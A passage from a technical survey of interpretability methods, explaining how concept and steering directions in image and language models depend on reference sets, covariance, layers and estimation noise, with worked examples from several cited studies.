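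Nicolson and colleagues studied a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma. Dermatologists describe features such as streaks as regular, irregular or absent. The concept classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate with 70 images per concept and random skin images as references. Accuracy rose to 60 to 75% when the references were images labelled "absent".

The target depends on whether the references are random skin images or "absent" images. Some random skin images show irregular streaks. If a share q of the references do and the rest have no streaks, the target keeps its direction but its length is multiplied by 1 − q, which makes the estimate noisier. If the random images also include regular streaks, the target turns towards the difference between irregular and regular streaks. With "absent" images as references, the vector includes whatever the two kinds of streak have in common.

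The composition of the two sets can matter even when each example has the correct label. Schnoor and colleagues encountered this in their bird photographs, where an attribute is common in some species and rare in others. Let species s make up a share pₛ of the concept set and qₛ of the reference set, with means μ₁ₛ and μ₀ₛ. Summing over species,

δ = Σₛ pₛ(μ₁ₛ − μ₀ₛ) + Σₛ (pₛ − qₛ)μ₀ₛ.

The first sum is the effect of the attribute within species, and the second comes only from the difference in species mix between the concept set and the references. For example, two species might have means 10 apart, with an attribute that moves activations by 2 at right angles to that difference. If one species makes up 80% of the concept set but 20% of the references, the second sum has length 6, and δ points 72 degrees away from the attribute's direction.

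Schnoor and colleagues therefore also computed a species-balanced direction, which averages the within-species differences and gives each species equal weight. Balancing can reduce precision somewhat. In the example, with 100 examples per set and a total spread of 100 within each species, it raises the total variance from 2.3 to 3.1, but this increase is small compared with the squared length of the systematic error it removes, which is 36.

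The bird experiment also shows that noise can hide a wrong target. Schnoor and colleagues measured the error of class scores against the balanced direction, and for some smoothed scores this error rose slightly as the samples grew. This happened because the scores were converging on the pooled target, and the gap between the two targets became easier to see as the noise fell. The share of inputs with positive sensitivity also differed considerably between the two directions for many combinations of attribute and class.

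In a separate paper, Schnoor and colleagues warn that concept directions can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of references, and show that someone can shift the scores by choosing references with a result in mind. Repeating the analysis with new draws from the same reference population would not reveal this bias, because every draw would share it. Readers can judge the scores better if the analyst fixes the reference population in advance, describes it, and repeats the analysis with at least one other plausible population.

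### Three directions for one conflict

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied what language models do when the developer's instructions contradict the user's, for example when one demands JSON and the other plain English. They used activations at the last token of the input to compute directions that separate cases in which the model went on to follow the developer from cases in which it followed the user. The table gives the absolute cosines between the directions from three methods, averaged over layers.

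| Methods | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means and Fisher | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.031 |
| Difference of means and logistic regression | 0.069 | 0.111 | 0.049 |
| Fisher and logistic regression | 0.296 | 0.334 | 0.367 |

Two random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B have an average absolute cosine of 0.012, so the first cosine reported for this model is barely above chance. At its best layer, the Fisher direction reached 97% accuracy on this model, logistic regression 92% and the difference of means 81%, although Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the three methods as equivalent classifiers. A classifier that used only the type of conflict, its wording and which side made which demand reached 80%, so the difference of means added almost nothing to these surface features.

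Sampling noise could in principle explain even the lowest cosine. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted logistic regression to 5,000 examples, an aspect ratio of 0.82. If they used as many for the Fisher direction and the covariance were the identity, noise in S alone would reduce the cosine between the Fisher direction and the difference of means from 1 to about 0.43. With unequal variances, the cosine can fall much further. Suppose δ lies entirely in half of the coordinates, which have variance 1, the other coordinates have variance 0.001, and Δ = 9. The two targets are then identical, and the estimated Fisher direction is about 97% accurate, as observed. But inverting S adds so much noise to the low-variance coordinates that the cosine between the two estimates is about 0.02.

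The difference of means classifies only 81% of new examples correctly, which counts against this explanation. If the explanation were right, the accuracy would be above 99.99%. The low accuracy suggests that δ lies in directions with a lot of unrelated variation, which the Fisher direction avoids. Sampling error in a few dominant directions could also lower the accuracy, but with thousands of examples those directions would have to be extremely noisy. The targets can differ this much even without noise, because by Kantorovich's inequality the cosine between δ and β can be as low as 0.022 when the largest eigenvalue of Σ is about 8,300 times the smallest.

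The Fisher direction and logistic regression share a target when the classes are normal with a common covariance, so the gap between them needs a different explanation. Noise probably contributes a lot. At an aspect ratio of 0.82, a hyperplane can separate the samples, so the penalty strongly influences the logistic direction. Non-normal activations could add a difference between the targets themselves. The part of the gap due to noise and the penalty would shrink with more examples and a weaker penalty, and halving the data, as described above, would measure it.

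The most accurate direction was not the most effective for steering. On four of the conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in 13% of its coherent answers without steering and in 16% with the Fisher direction added. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also fitted a separate logistic regression to each conflict and added the average of the four directions, which raised the rate to 53%. With a somewhat smaller step, the average direction gave 40%, while the individual directions gave 11 to 26%. Averaging reduces both sampling noise and whatever is peculiar to one conflict, and the experiment does not show which effect mattered more. The researchers did not test steering with the difference of means.

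### Between the filter and the pattern

Sadeghi and Becker steered with the difference of means, d, and with a range of directions between it and a filter, given by the ridge family (S + λI)⁻¹d. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Because a larger step always steers more, they compared directions at step sizes that changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

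In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering was best at λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

The result for sentiment was less clear. The best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better. Sadeghi and Becker had computed the directions from full reviews but steered on short prompts. When they used the same texts for both, the advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The best direction for detection still differed from the best direction for steering in every case.

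The directions that Sadeghi and Becker estimated at λ = τ had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means. They used fewer examples than dimensions, so noise could lower the cosines, but a penalty of τ limits how much weight the low-variance directions can receive. With an identity covariance, the high-dimensional ridge formula gives a cosine of at least 0.91 for every aspect ratio. The lower observed cosines therefore require a few directions with far more variance than the rest, which ridge suppresses and the difference of means keeps.

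The part of the difference of means that lies in high-variance directions may be signal or noise, because its sampling error is largest there. Sadeghi and Becker found that the difference of means in Gemma had a large component that helped neither detection nor steering. This component could belong to δ, for instance because the two sets of texts differ in some irrelevant way, or it could be an accident of the sample. Computing the difference of means separately on two halves of the examples would distinguish these cases, since an accidental component would not recur.

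### Layers, related concepts and position

The target also depends on which layer the analyst uses. Nicolson and colleagues prove that vectors in two layers have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers is a linear map plus a function that repeats exactly along the first vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. In their experiments on synthetic images of coloured shapes, concept classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested, yet the concept "cross" appeared to raise the output for solid red squares in one layer and lower it in another.

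Nicolson and colleagues measured how well layers agree on whether a concept raises or lowers the output for a class, scoring an even split as 0 and full agreement as 1. The score was 0.5 or less for 23% of concept-class pairs on the synthetic images and 14% on ordinary photographs. They recommend computing concept vectors in several layers rather than one.

Nicolson and colleagues' second recommendation is to check the cosines between related concepts against the relationships one would expect, and to treat a high TCAV score for one concept as possible evidence of another. This is because concepts can be entangled, meaning that their vectors overlap because the network has learned to associate them. In a network trained on images in which only triangles could be red, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were positively related, and "red" received a high TCAV score for the class of striped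 triangles, although colour did not define that class. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it probably wasn't relying on red. Mutually exclusive colours often had negative cosines, which means that the vector for "red" also represents "not blue" and "not green".

In image networks whose layers keep a grid of locations, the target direction can depend on where the concept appears in the images. If the striped objects in a concept set are mostly on the left, the vector represents stripes on the left. To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues reshape the vector into the layer's grid and plot its length at each position. A single vector can look lopsided by chance, even when the concept set has no preferred side, but this imbalance cancels over repeated training runs. An imbalance that remains in the average over many redraws is part of the target direction.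 Such an imbalance can also be useful. Nicolson and colleagues compared vectors for stripes on the left with vectors for stripes on the right and showed that a network responded to stripes differently depending on where they appeared.
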